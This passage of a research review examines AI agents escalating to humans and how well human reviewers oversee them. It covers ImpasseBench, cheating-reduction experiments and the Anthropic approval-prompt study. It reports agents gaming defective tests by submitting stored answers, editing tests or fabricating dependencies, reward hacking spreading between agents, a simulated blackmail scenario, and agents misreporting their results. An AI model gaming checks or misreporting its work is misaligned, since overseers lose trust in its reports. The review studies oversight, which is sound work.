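The tool also led to some premature handoffs. In one condition, the agent's working environment failed twice and then recovered. In ten of 816 runs with the tool, Terra (nine runs) or Kimi (one run) escalated without having repaired anything. All ten runs failed, though the agents could have finished the work by continuing. Across all models, success on tasks with temporary faults barely changed.

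Whether the tool helps overall depends on how often each kind of fault occurs. At the benchmark's rates, in 500 runs with a lasting barrier and 500 with a temporary fault, the tool would prevent unsafe requests in about 16 runs and cause about 3 premature handoffs. If temporary faults were more than five times as common as lasting barriers, premature handoffs would outnumber the runs made safer. But a premature handoff would usually do less harm than an unsafe request, because it mostly wastes time.

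Qwen3-Coder 30B mostly ignored the tool. This made little difference to safety, because the model usually stopped by itself and marked its work as unverified. However, it rarely requested the help it needed. Chen and colleagues then tested a monitor on this model with new tasks. When the monitor detected a pattern of failures, it showed the agent the evidence again and offered a partly completed ticket. The model escalated in 42.5% of runs with lasting barriers, up from 16.3%.

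In this second experiment, a script removed the barrier after each escalation so the agent could continue. With the monitor, the share of runs that ended in a successful repair rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. About half of the agents that received help succeeded, with or without the monitor, so the gain came mainly from more agents asking for help.

### What the tickets contained

A ticket is useful only if the person who receives it can act on it. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Terra rate 3,149 tickets from the first experiment. Nearly all fully described the barrier, the help needed and the condition for resuming work. But 35.7% only partly described what the agent had done, what remained and what it had tested. Someone working from such a ticket might repeat the agent's work or trust an untested change.

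Terra rated 74.1% of all tickets as giving the recipient enough to act on. The figure was 52.7% for Kimi, which escalated often, and 86.9% for Qwen3-Coder 30B, which rarely did. These ratings are only a rough guide. Terra gave its own tickets the highest marks, although it was not told which model had written each one, and the researchers did not check its ratings against human ones. The ratings also did not cover whether the tickets were accurate.

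### A channel, a policy or both

Gomez tested whether giving agents a channel for reporting problems reduces cheating on programming tasks with defective checkers. Some checkers reject valid answers, and others contain wrong answers of their own. An agent cheats if it submits stored answers instead of a real solution, or if it changes the tests. The experiment varied whether the agent had the channel and whether its workspace contained a written policy against cheating. Eight models each attempted nine tasks five times under each of the four combinations, for 360 runs per combination.

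| Share of runs with cheating | No policy | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| No channel | 23.6% | 9.7% |
| Channel | 15.0% | 5.3% |

The policy had the larger effect, but the channel seems to have helped about as much with the policy as without it. Gomez estimates that the channel alone cut the odds of cheating by a factor of 2.1 and the policy alone by a factor of 4.1. If their effects were independent, the two together would cut the odds by a factor of about 8.8, close to the measured 9.2. Agents produced correct solutions about as often with both measures (52.5%) as with neither (50.6%).

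The experiment used only nine problems, and the cheating rate with neither measure ranged from 2.5% to 77.5% across them. In a more conservative analysis, the combined factor is 5.6, with a plausible range of 2.1 to 14.6. The rates also depend on how cheating is defined. In 70 of the 95 runs where an agent changed the tests, its solution was correct. Without those runs, the rates would be 15.3% with neither measure, 10.6% with the channel, 4.7% with the policy and 3.6% with both, so the order stays the same.

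With both measures, six of the eight models stopped cheating, and only the two Gemini models still cheated. With the channel alone, Gemini 3.5 Flash cheated in 13 of 45 runs, up from 11 with neither measure, and GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in 8, up from 7. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

Agents cheated in only 2 of the 154 runs in which they filed a report. Gomez takes this as a sign that the channel redirects agents from cheating to reporting. That may be true, but the agents that reported could also be ones that would not have cheated anyway. An earlier experiment by Gomez found a larger effect in a simulated blackmail scenario, where a channel cut the rate of harmful actions across ten models from 38.73% to 1.21%.

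### The channel or the permission

Escalation tools usually come with instructions that encourage their use. In Gomez's experiment, the instructions described escalating as a normal part of responsible work and "always preferable to gaming the tests". For agents that also had the policy, the instructions added that escalating did not count as failing the task. Agents might cheat less because they have a way to escalate, or because they have been told they need not finish. Gomez acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

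Two of Gomez's results suggest that what a model is told affects how often it cheats, even if it never uses the channel. A short instruction not to cheat, with no channel or policy document, cut cheating to 16.9%, nearly as much as the channel did. When Gemini 3.5 Flash had both the channel and the policy, it never used the channel, yet it cheated in 8 of 45 runs, compared with 14 with the policy alone. That difference may be chance, but if it is real, use of the channel can't explain it.

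ImpasseBench has a similar problem because its tool came with an instruction to use it for lasting barriers. Agents could end a run honestly with or without the tool, so the tool may have worked mainly by making clear that asking for help was acceptable.

In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, a student report from Uppsala University, Matter (2026) tried Gomez's measures on a different task. The agent had to make a project's tests pass, but the project required a software package the agent could not obtain. The tests could pass only if the agent made up a substitute for the package or changed the tests, so any pass counted as cheating. The table shows how many of 16 runs ended in cheating.

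| What the agent received | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 16 | 16 |
| Channel | 16 | 16 |
| General policy against cheating | 16 | 16 |
| General policy and channel | 16 | 5 |
| Policy that also forbids substitutes | 14 | 3 |
| Policy that also forbids substitutes, and channel | 2 | 0 |
| Strict rule in the main instructions | 3 | 0 |
| Strict rule, and channel that ends the run | 0 | 0 |

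The channel alone had no effect, and neither model ever used it, even though it came with Gomez's encouraging words. A likely reason is that the agents did not regard making a substitute as cheating, so they saw nothing to report. In earlier runs on another system, agents that had a rule against substitutes sometimes quoted the rule and then described the substitute as part of the expected setup.

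Once a rule named the forbidden act, Qwen's cheating fell from 14 runs to 2 when a channel was added, but the wording also changed from telling the agent not to complete the task to telling it to escalate. The strict rule shows the channel's effect more clearly. That rule alone prevented most of the cheating, and adding a channel that ended the run mainly prevented fruitless work. With only the rule, Qwen cheated in 3 of 16 runs and kept working until the step limit in the other 13. With the channel as well, it stopped and reported failure in 15 of 16.

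The same measures did not carry over easily to two existing setup systems. In one, Qwen still cheated in all 16 runs when it could escalate with an added text command in the system's usual format. It stopped cheating only after Matter turned every action into a formal tool call and replaced instructions that repeatedly urged the agent to pass the tests. With 16 runs per condition and two impossible projects, these experiments can detect only large effects.

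*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) provides better evidence that a way to exit the task helps beyond permission to stop. Its coding tasks have tests that contradict the written requirements, and agents were told to stop and explain if they found such a contradiction. GPT-5 still cheated on 54% of one set of realistic repairs. Stopping to explain didn't end the task, because the system reported the failed tests and gave the agent another turn.

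Zhong and colleagues then let agents flag a task for human intervention, which ended the run immediately. Cheating fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but much less for Claude Opus 4.1. The agents already had permission to stop, so permission alone can't explain the drop. But the agents were also instructed to use the new option, and it gave them fewer turns in which to cheat.

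On simpler tasks, stricter instructions can be enough to prevent most cheating, even without an option to hand off. On short programming problems, they cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% and o3's from more than 85% to 33%.

A cleaner experiment would give some agents a tool with a neutral description, some a sentence saying they may leave the task unfinished, some both, and some neither. A developer who plans to add both doesn't need to know which one works unless someone later shortens the instructions or moves the tool into a system that pushes agents to finish.

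### When other agents cheat

Other signals can also outweigh permission to stop. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave tasks from ImpossibleBench to teams of agents with a shared record of one another's work. The instructions forbade cheating and told every agent to write "ABORT" and explain if it could not complete the task as specified.

GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in 7% of cases when working alone. In teams, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted then cheated too. Acceptance increased cheating even without an example to copy. When agents working alone read that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who saw an empty record and weren't told this.

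A teammate's decision to abort did little to reduce cheating. When an honest agent's abort note appeared in the record alongside an accepted cheat, 78 of 84 agents still cheated, compared with 81 without the note. When nobody had yet accepted the cheat, a warning in the team's chat cut the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. In all 84 cases where Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat, it did not cheat and reported the faulty test.

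Every agent in Vaid's experiments had the option to abort, so the experiments can't show whether that option reduced cheating. They do show that the option can fail badly when the system appears to reward agents for not aborting. An automatic check gave the approvals in these experiments, but a reviewer who approves bad work might have the same effect on other agents that see the approval.

### How far the results apply to real work

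The researchers created the faults deliberately, and almost all the tasks involve code. Agents may behave differently if they suspect a test. Matter made the projects more realistic after an agent remarked that one looked like a test setup.

The rate of cheating also depends heavily on the task. With no added safeguards, GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in 16% of Gomez's runs and all of Matter's. A developer therefore can't expect the reduction measured on one set of tasks to hold on another. Agents may also fail to notice that they need help, as happened when Trinh and colleagues removed details from tasks. The barriers in ImpasseBench, by contrast, produce clear error messages.

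### Reducing harm without a good reviewer

In the main ImpasseBench experiment, unsafe requests fell even though nobody read the tickets. At the measured rates, the escalation tool would prevent unsafe requests in about 320 of every 10,000 runs with a lasting barrier. An escalation channel may lead the agent to file a report instead of attempting a harmful action, whereas an approval prompt relies on a reviewer to refuse the action.

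Here a handoff can reduce risk even if the reviewer decides no better than the agent, which is an exception to the earlier condition, but only while the agent stays stopped. If nobody answers the ticket, the repair remains unfinished, which is often tolerable. If the reviewer grants every request, the result depends on why the barrier was there. In one ticket, Gemini asked for permission to write to a locked folder. Granting it would be right if a faulty setup had locked the folder, but would defeat the restriction if someone had locked it on purpose.

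The script in the monitor experiment behaved like a reviewer who grants every request. It did well because every barrier was a fault blocking legitimate work. None of these experiments tested requests that a reviewer should refuse, or measured whether real people would recognize such requests.

Reports can also reveal defects, but this benefit depends on a person acting on them. In Gomez's runs with a channel, automated monitoring of the agents' reasoning and code comments identified the real defect in 38.2% of cases, and adding the agents' reports raised this to 48.3%. All but one of the 154 reports named the actual defect. Unless someone reads the reports and repairs the checker, every new agent will meet the same broken task, and some may cheat. The experiments also ended too soon for agents to learn from experience whether anyone answers, so they can't show whether a neglected channel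 would keep its effect.

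## Experiments on people: whether reviewers catch what they are given

An approval prompt protects people only if the reviewer refuses harmful actions. Anthropic tested how often people do so in an experiment it published in August 2026. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

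Just 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

### What the overlap implies

The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
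| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the testers or the classifier could block a command, together they would stop 943, or 89.6%, only 6 more than the classifier alone. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed. Some dangerous commands were probably harder for both to detect.

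Who makes the final decision matters much more. If the testers could overrule the classifier and judged the 937 commands it blocked as they did in the experiment, 800 would run, and the share stopped would drop from 89% to 13%. People may well be more suspicious of a command that a classifier has flagged, but unless they are far more suspicious, reviewers like these should be able to block commands the classifier allows but not to allow commands it blocks.

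Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's block rate stayed flat. Even fresh testers missed about five dangerous commands in six, so fatigue could explain the decline but can't be the main reason for the low overall rate. Some of the decline may also reflect which testers saw the dangerous prompt late. People who click through prompts quickly reach their fiftieth sooner, so careless testers could be over-represented in that group unless the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point.

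The sample is large enough that chance hardly affects the result, but the experiment has other limits. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result when it made that product the default. The testers were not risking their own projects. The commands were also all dangerous as written. A user might do better when the danger depends on the user's intent, as with the request to cancel a job, because a classifier has no special access to that intent.

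Anthropic also reports no false-alarm rates for the experiment, so it is unclear how many harmless commands each side stopped. This makes the testers' result hard to interpret. Claude Code's real users refuse about 3% of permission prompts. If the testers refused ordinary prompts about as often, stopping 5% of dangerous commands late in a session was little better than refusing at random.

### Deferring to a suggestion

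Automation bias could account for many of these approvals. An approval prompt presents a machine's proposal, which a reviewer can accept with one keystroke, while refusing it means working out what to do instead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra work or when they viewed AI more favourably.

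Some of the largest effects come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
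|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were right, so experience mainly helped readers resist wrong ones. But even the most experienced readers got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

The gap between the columns combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) uses a cleaner measure from earlier work by Goddard and colleagues, which counts the cases where someone first judges correctly and then switches to the machine's wrong answer. Another way is to compare people with and without advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports a simulation of this kind with 223 health professionals. Correct advice made them far more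 likely to decide correctly, and wrong advice made them much less accurate than they were without advice. The paper also reports that people defer more when a machine's output is harder to check, which is a bad sign for agents because their work is often long and technical.

### Tired reviewers and rare dangers

A reviewer who has approved 50 harmless commands has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too. If one prompt in 100 is dangerous, someone who approves everything without reading is right 99% of the time. Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that incentives partly explain this inattention. As a system becomes more accurate, the person working with it gains less from making an effort, so their combined performance can fall even though the system has improved.

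People are also more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in images that resembled X-rayed luggage. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. They had no other task and knew exactly what to look for, unlike a developer in the middle of a project.

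An experiment in which dangerous actions were common gave very different results from Anthropic's. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, purchases and private data. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action, a second relied on automated review, and a third wrote rules in advance. Yan's figures imply that the first group stopped about 60% of the overreaching actions and automated review stopped about 54%.

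People who see 18 prompts, seven of them bad, can therefore do about as well as a model. Rarity can't explain all of the difference from Anthropic's 13.6%, since the actions, the people and the automated reviewers also differed. Yan's participants had practised on examples of each kind of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something, and supervising the agent was their whole task. Their 60% is probably a poor guide to how they would do if the agent overreached only twice in a month.

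### Losing the skill to check

Practice affects reviewers over a much longer period than one session. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a system does, the less its operator practises the work or follows the situation, and the less prepared they are when they have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues apply this idea to AI agents.

Some of the most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors find growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so other changes over the same period may have contributed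 to the drop.

No comparable measurement exists for people who supervise coding agents, though some of them suspect the same thing. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users for *Looks Fine to Me*, and one said "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI". One-session experiments like Anthropic's can't detect such a loss, so they may overstate how well the same people would review after a year of leaving the work to an agent.

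### Relying on the agent's own account

Even a skilled and alert reviewer can judge only what they can see, and much of that comes from the agent. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a technology company use Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and shows its plan, steps and screenshots. Of the 31 attempts that ran to completion, 16 ended with a wrong result, although the user could step in at any time. In one, the agent logged that it had added three items to a shopping cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two.

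The researchers then tried other ways of presenting the agent's work. The design that set out the task's requirements helped people find the most errors, and a flowchart of the process helped least. People who accepted a wrong answer often did so because the agent's process looked "reasonable", though an agent can follow a sensible plan and still read the wrong price off a page.

In a last study, also with 12 people, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested an improved interface that listed the requirements and the agent's assumptions. They report effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, where 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. People took less time to find errors (g = −0.65), but their accuracy barely changed (g = 0.18), though 12 people are too few to rule out a useful gain. More worrying, when people missed an error, they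 were considerably more confident that the agent was right (g = 0.85), and reviewers who feel sure stop looking for errors.

Dissanayake and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a controlled experiment. They gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent and tracked their gaze, heart rate and clicks. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a hidden defect but passed the available checks, and sometimes visibly failed them. Participants readily found the faults that caused a visible failure, but they often missed the hidden ones while feeling highly confident. Many had checked the code, but with generic tests that could not have exposed the defect, and some produced evidence of the defect but misread it.

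A company that audits its reviewers by time spent on a screen, number of tests run and the reviewers' own confidence can get good results on all three while defects still get through.

Approval prompts often give people even less information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports about agents and users' files, counts 31 in which the prompt was uninformative. Such prompts show a command but not its effect on the files. A request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains, and even someone who read the prompt carefully couldn't tell that the code was dangerous.

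### People and AI against the better of the two

The experiments described so far tested whether reviewers missed errors. A larger body of research tests whether a person and an AI together do better than either would alone, which is the complementarity that Donahue and colleagues analyse mathematically. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In over 95% of the systems, the AI gave its input and the person made the final decision, much as with an approval prompt.

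In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies. This time, AI agents searched for the papers, screened them and extracted the data.

| Combination compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of people and AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

In both analyses, AI helps people, but the combination of person and AI still tends to do worse than the better of the two alone. With a g of −0.35, an average result from the combination would rank at about the 36th percentile of results from the better one alone. The second row of the 2026 analysis uses only 171 of its 1,955 measured effects, because few studies test the AI alone. The researchers also checked only small samples of the AI agents' work, 30 papers at each stage.

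The averages hide a split that matters more for handoffs. In the 2024 analysis, the combination beat both when the person alone was better than the AI (g = 0.46) and lost to the AI when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One set of experiments shows both results with the same design and an equally accurate AI:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
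| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

In the hotel-review task, people improved with the AI's help but overruled it too often when it was right. In the bird task, they knew enough to tell its good suggestions from its bad ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. This supports the condition that a reviewer should make better decisions than the agent. It also implies that handoffs will stop helping on more and more tasks as agents become better than their reviewers.

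These averages can overstate or understate how much a reviewer reduces harm. Most experiments count every error equally, so a reviewer who lowers average accuracy could still be worthwhile if they stop the few worst actions. The comparison is also slightly biased against the combination, because the higher of two noisy averages tends to be inflated by chance. And in most of the experiments the person looks at every case, while a well-designed handoff gives them only some. The 2024 analysis found just three experiments that split the work in advance, and their gain was too uncertain to rely on (g = 0.22). In the 2026 analysis, dividing the work was associated with better results than sharing every decision, but the studies that divided it may have differed in other ways too.

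### Fair and discriminatory recommendations

Reviewers may also be meant to stop a system from treating people unfairly, which is one reason EU law requires human oversight of some AI systems. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan, chose one applicant from each pair, and earned more if that applicant had done well in an earlier task.

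About a third of participants chose without AI. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw recommendations from a "generic" model that used both, strongly favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

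Participants followed the two models equally often, so the warning did not make them more selective. Without AI, they favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared but the nationality bias remained. With the generic model, they favoured men and also disadvantaged Italian applicants.

But participants did not follow either model closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by following the recommendations. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the problem was algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

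With either failing, reviewers protect applicants only if they reject bad recommendations more often than good ones. These professionals didn't, and telling them to trust the machine less would not have fixed that.

Interviews and workshops with 13 of the participants suggest one reason, which is that they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends providing such guidance and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and biases. The experiment did not test either measure.

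### Where reviewers do better

People seem less prone to automation bias when they have a stake in the task and expertise in it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Most of the nine used online crowdworkers on tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend, or experts on tasks unlike their own work. Experts doing something close to their real job showed much weaker bias or none. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise found that crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants. Anthropic's testers were professionals, but the work wasn't theirs, so a developer protecting their own production database may well do better than 13.6%.

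But the radiologists were experts reading mammograms, and the Joint Research Centre's participants did hiring or lending for a living. Caring about the result doesn't guarantee attention to every part of the work either. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. This may be because they use agents more, but there is little reason here to expect that awareness alone makes people careful.

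People also help when their mistakes differ from the machine's. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined doctors and AI models were more accurate than groups of either kind alone, because the doctors' and models' errors tended to cancel out. This method pools separate diagnoses rather than asking a doctor to approve the AI's. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers also approved 110 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so adding their refusals to the classifier's gained almost nothing.

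### Tested remedies

**Deciding first.** An AI's answer has less chance to sway people who form their own judgment before they see it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two other ways of slowing people down, such as making them wait for the answer, in an experiment with 199 people. Together, the three designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so users who can choose their settings are likely to turn such a design off. Deciding first also takes longer, because the reviewer has to do the task as well as check the answer. It suits loan applications better than shell commands, because a reviewer can hardly judge a command before seeing it.

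Asking reviewers to approve fewer requests should leave them more attention for each one. Turan finds that when reviewers tire, safety is highest when they are sent fewer than all requests. Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of the gain. If a reviewer catches 17% of dangerous commands in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that, the chance of catching one dangerous command at a random point in a 200-prompt session is 8%. Removing 150 harmless prompts would roughly double that to 17%, which is still poor.

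How the number of prompts is reduced also matters. Yan's third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence. This cut prompts from 18 to 10.9 per person, but the share of overreaching actions the group stopped was 20 percentage points lower than in the group that decided on each action individually. It did not reliably save time either, once writing the rules was included. The rules failed mostly because participants did not use them to forbid anything. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions themselves, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through.

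**Planted test cases.** A company can measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting known errors, as Anthropic did with one per person. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests comparing that rate with the reviewers' rate when they have enough time, to distinguish overload from lack of skill. About 60 planted cases are enough to measure a catch rate near 80% to within ten percentage points. It is less clear whether planting also keeps reviewers alert. It should help if reviewers miss dangers partly because they rarely see them, but reviewers might also learn to recognise the planted cases.

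**Independent information.** Giving reviewers the relevant evidence accounted for most of the improvement in the earlier test of approval screens for harmful sequences. The experiments by Dissanayake and by Grunde-McLaughlin suggest that the value of evidence depends on its source. People noticed a failing test, which comes from running the code, while a tidier version of the agent's own account saved time and raised confidence without clearly improving accuracy. For the job that a user wants to cancel, the prompt should therefore show the owner's name from the cluster's records, not the agent's statement that the job belongs to the user. The main expense is building such a lookup for each type of action.

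**Exposing people's own bias.** In a résumé-screening experiment at the University of Washington, participants chose three of five candidates to interview using simulated AI recommendations, some of which were racially biased. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test designed to detect unconscious bias. Giving the test takes little effort, but most of the bias remained.

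A second reviewer helps to the extent that they catch what the first one misses. Two people who each catch 80% of harmful actions would together catch 96% if their mistakes were unrelated. Pairing weak reviewers helps less. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6%, and at that rate two reviewers would catch 25% and it would take 16 to match the classifier. If each of the 16 also refused 3% of the agent's harmless actions, and any one refusal was enough to block an action, together they would block 39% of them. Real reviewers would do worse, because people tend to miss the same things. A second reviewer who can see that a colleague has already approved the action may also defer to that approval.

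## Evidence from systems in use

Short experiments with paid testers don't show what happens when handoffs are part of someone's ordinary job. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* at Taobao, the main online marketplace of the Chinese company Alibaba. In August 2024, Alibaba ran a randomized experiment in which some of its customer-service workers supervised an AI agent. The data cover 647 workers and 680,676 chats.

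### The Alibaba experiment

Alibaba randomly assigned 302 workers to supervise the agent and 345 to work without it. The agent handled only standardized requests, which made up 5.8% of all chats. Each supervising worker monitored these chats while answering other customers, usually with about three chats open at once. Workers without the agent handled both kinds of request.

A chat could pass from the agent to the worker in three ways. One monitoring program escalated it if the request went beyond what the agent could do (a technical escalation). Another escalated it if the customer showed frustration or doubt (an emotional escalation). The worker could also take over before either program reacted. In each case, the worker then finished the chat.

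In one example, a customer had paid 653 and got back only 598. The agent replied that the refund had gone through and there was no issue. The worker who took over found that the refund had left out a service fee, and returned the rest.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues measured how long chats lasted, how often customers contacted Taobao again about the same issue within seven days, and how customers rated the service on a scale of 1 to 5. Only 17% of chats received a rating. The table shows the effect of introducing the agent on each measure, relative to workers who didn't have it.

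| | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests the agent could take | −15% | +2.3 points (unclear) | −0.41 |
| All other requests | −2% | +0.2 points (unclear) | +0.09 |
| All chats | −3% | +0.3 points (unclear) | +0.06 (unclear) |

Customers with standardized requests were less satisfied, even though they got faster service. The agent probably also reduced slightly the share of problems solved. When Wang, Zhu and colleagues analysed the data by the hour, repeat contacts rose by 2.5 points, which was statistically significant. They conclude that the agent had little effect on whether problems were solved, because the rise could be due to chance when the data are analysed by the day.

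Other customers benefited, even though the agent never spoke to them. Workers who had the agent's help switched away from these chats less often and spent about six seconds less per chat on something else. These requests were 94% of the total, so their small gain in ratings offset the large loss on the rest, and Taobao's average rating showed almost no change.

### Four ways an agent's chat could end

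Workers eventually took over in 65% of the agent's chats. To see how these went, the researchers matched each of 11,069 chats that began with the agent to a similar one that a person handled from the start.

| How the chat ended | Share | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation | 44% | +21% | +0.4 points | −0.01 |
| Emotional escalation | 9% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
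| Worker took over unprompted | 12% | +10% | −3.2 points | −0.52 |
| No handoff | 35% | −48% | −0.6 points | −0.86 |

The paper reports changes in duration of 19.1%, 40.8%, 9.5% and −64.6%, but these are differences in the logarithm of duration. The table shows them as ordinary percentages.

Technical escalations took longer than fully human chats but were similar in quality. The margins of error, about 0.17 for the rating and 2 points for repeat contacts, are narrow enough to rule out a large loss of quality. After emotional escalations, customers were less satisfied and made repeat contacts more often. Repeat contacts fell when workers took over unprompted, but this is weak evidence of a benefit because the plausible range runs from a fall of about 7 points to a slight rise.

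Customers whose chats stayed with the agent came back no more often than those a person had served, but their ratings were 0.86 lower. Wang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that customers disliked how the agent communicated. When ratings are weighted by share of chats, this group accounts for about two thirds of the total loss in ratings, so even perfect handling of the escalated chats would have recovered only about a third. Handing off more chats might recover more, but would use up the time the agent saves.

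### What randomization covers

Because Alibaba assigned workers at random, the first table shows the effect of introducing a supervised agent. The type of handoff depended on how each chat went, so it was not random. Matching is meant to make up for this by comparing chats with similar customers, workers, issues and opening messages.

But an opening message doesn't reveal everything about how a chat will go. Some customers who lost patience with the agent would have lost patience with a person too, while many of the customers matched to them stayed calm, so the comparison probably exaggerates the harm in emotionally escalated chats. For chats with no handoff, it probably understates the harm. Those chats went smoothly enough that neither program reacted, while some of the matched chats handled by people will have turned out to be difficult, so the real loss in ratings may be more than 0.86.

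The randomized result is a partial check on the matched estimates. The four matched estimates average a fall in ratings of about 0.45, close to the 0.41 in the randomized comparison. The results for duration are less close, with a fall of 9% compared with 15%. Even where the averages agree, individual estimates may be wrong, because biases in opposite directions can cancel out.

A more basic limitation is that every comparison is with a person who handled the whole chat, not with an agent that carried on after a program detected a problem. A customer who came back after an emotional escalation might have fared much worse without it. To measure the benefit of the handoff itself, Alibaba would have to delay or withhold some escalations at random.

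### Early and late takeovers

Emotional escalations came later than other handoffs. Workers contributed 43% of the exchanges in these chats, compared with 65% after technical escalations and 60% when they took over unprompted. These shares imply that the customer had already gone through about seven exchanges with the agent, compared with three or four in the other chats. Waiting is worthwhile when it brings evidence, but a program that detects frustration can act only after some harm has happened, because the frustration is itself a harm.

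Workers also seem to have tried less hard in these chats. They sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with about 10 in the other two groups. Wang, Zhu and colleagues used a language model to rate what the workers wrote, and checked a sample of its ratings against human ones. The model rated workers as proactive in 44% of emotional escalations and about 57% of the others. It also rated their solutions in emotional escalations as less specific, but found as much empathy. The researchers attribute this to workers putting less effort into chats they think are beyond repair.

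The differences are modest. Workers had 5.1 exchanges with the customer after an emotional escalation and about 5.4 after the other kinds, a gap that could be chance. Their lower share of the conversation mostly reflects how much the agent had already said, and they may also have had less left to ask. Pay could have played some part, but it can't explain why one kind of handoff went worse, because workers appear to have earned a flat amount for all three kinds, without the quality bonus they earned on other requests.

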